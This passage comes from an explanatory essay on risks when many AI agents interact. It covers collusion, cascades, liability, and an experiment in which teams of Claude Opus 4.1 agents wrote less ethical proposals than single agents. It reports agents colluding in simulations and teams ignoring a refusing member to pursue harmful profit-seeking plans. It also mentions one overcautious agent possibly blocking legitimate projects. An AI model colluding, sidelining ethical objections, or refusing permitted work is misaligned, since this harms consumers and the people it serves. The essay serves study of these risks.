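- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, competitive pressures that favour bad behaviour, feedback loops, difficulty making believable promises, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and security weaknesses.

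A company whose agents share one goal mostly risks miscoordination, while an ecosystem risks all three types of failure. Agents can obstruct each other even when their users get on well. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems that make the group's results worse. A lead agent can help, but a group that formed by itself may not have one.

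Collusion is especially hard to police because it benefits the agents' owners. In a study cited by Reid and colleagues, Assad and colleagues examined German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In areas with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36%, although the programs had no direct way to communicate. Such software can learn that rivals match every price cut, so cutting prices wins no customers. Drivers then pay more, even though the stations' logs contain no agreement to raise prices.

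These programs weren't built on language models, but language-model agents have colluded in simulations. To catch collusion, Reid and colleagues want marketplaces to monitor prices across all sellers. Putting every station's agent under one owner wouldn't help drivers, because that owner could raise all the prices directly.

In a cascade, agents react to each other so quickly that a small change becomes a large one. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and a million customers' agents switch to it within a minute. The insurer can't handle the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then has the same problem. A similar cascade among automated trading programs may have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value.

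A marketplace's circuit breakers can slow a cascade, but in an open environment a cascade can cross several platforms, and no operator can halt all of them. Reid and colleagues say it is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when many agents contribute to a harm. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, under which courts can hold a firm liable as a single entity without working out which employee was at fault. They think the law could treat a group of agents similarly. This could work for a stable group with money to pay compensation, but agents that met online and worked together for ten minutes may have no lasting membership or shared funds.

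### Why aligning each agent isn't enough

Developers try to align their agents, meaning they train them to behave as people intend. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent in a network to be aligned, but they don't think this would make the network safe, because harmful group behaviour may be impossible to predict from the properties of the members. They compare groups of agents to corporations, which can have aims and abilities that none of their employees has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the same concern, that simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals of its own.

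Hammond and colleagues give a simpler reason. Two agents that each serve their own principals faithfully can still end up in conflict if those principals want incompatible things.

A group can also go wrong when its members agree on the goal and behave well. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that agents that would never spread misinformation alone may still amplify a false belief together. Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each can read the earlier answers and has its own evidence, which is right 70% of the time. Each gives the answer best supported by all this information, and follows its own evidence in a tie.

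If the first two agents are both wrong, which happens 9% of the time, the third should copy them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later agent does the same. If the first two are both right (49%), the rest copy the right answer. If they disagree, the next two agents are in the same position as the first two. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many agents take part. If 101 agents voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

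No agent in this example has a fault that a test could find. The solution is to change the procedure so that agents answer before they can read each other's answers. A single owner or the operator of a federated system can impose that rule, but nobody can impose it on the public internet.

In an experiment, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks where harmful choices could improve business results. Ten tasks were based on real cases in which US regulators had acted against companies, and involved writing a consultant's proposal. The other two involved writing software, such as a news recommender in a market where false stories attracted more views.

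Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, using criteria adapted from the company's published principles for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on average. Part of the gap came from single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned a perfect score. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a plan to expand a social media business, single agents scored 6.53 and teams 3.41.

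The transcripts help explain why. When one agent in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so its objection rarely reached the final proposal. Agents with narrow tasks also tended to lose track of ethical limits that applied to the whole job. Simple reviews didn't close the gap. A rule that any member's refusal stops the work might do better, but it would also let one overcautious agent block legitimate projects.

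All the agents in these teams had one owner, so the results count against managed teams as well as ecosystems. They also support the argument for central testing, because the researchers found the problem by running the same model alone and in a team. That comparison would be much harder for companies whose agents interact in a marketplace.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. An AI model did most of the scoring, although people who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source found a gap too. The researchers chose tasks that put profit and ethics in conflict. They don't suggest that every model behaves this way, and Opus 4.1 is now well behind the leading models.

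*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing the order in which agents act can greatly change the outcome, even when they all have the same ethical instructions. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that none of the studies it discusses establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments therefore show that today's alignment training doesn't reliably carry over to groups of agents. The claim that even perfect alignment would not be enough depends on arguments like the one about agents copying each other's answers.

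### Should safety determine what gets built?

Reid and colleagues describe two options for companies that want their agents to operate in open environments. Companies can restrict an agent to a few tools and fixed procedures, which makes it safer but less useful, or they can adopt voluntary standards and help build the shared systems that let agents verify each other. Reid and colleagues argue that identity systems, emergency stops and monitoring will be much cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on a network that lacks them.

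Companies can't settle this alone, because some of the harm falls on others. A petrol station that profits from collusion has little reason to choose a market that prevents it. Regulators should therefore consider governance needs when deciding which systems to allow, and companies should consider them when deciding which systems they prefer.

A sensible rule would depend on how easily people can undo a mistake. If an agent books the wrong restaurant table, its user can cancel, so letting it deal with unfamiliar agents does little harm. But nobody can take back medical records once an unknown agent has copied them. When a mistake can't be undone, regulators could require an identifiable owner on each side, logs that both can check and a person's approval, whether one company runs all the agents or several do.

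Safety rules can also protect powerful companies from competition. A large shop could cite security as a reason to admit only its own agent, and customers would find it hard to tell whether the danger was real. A rule requiring every agent that spends money to have an identifiable, insured owner would not leave that choice to the shop. But Meta could easily afford the insurance, while the volunteers behind OpenClaw might not be able to, so even a neutral rule could push people towards agents from a few large suppliers.
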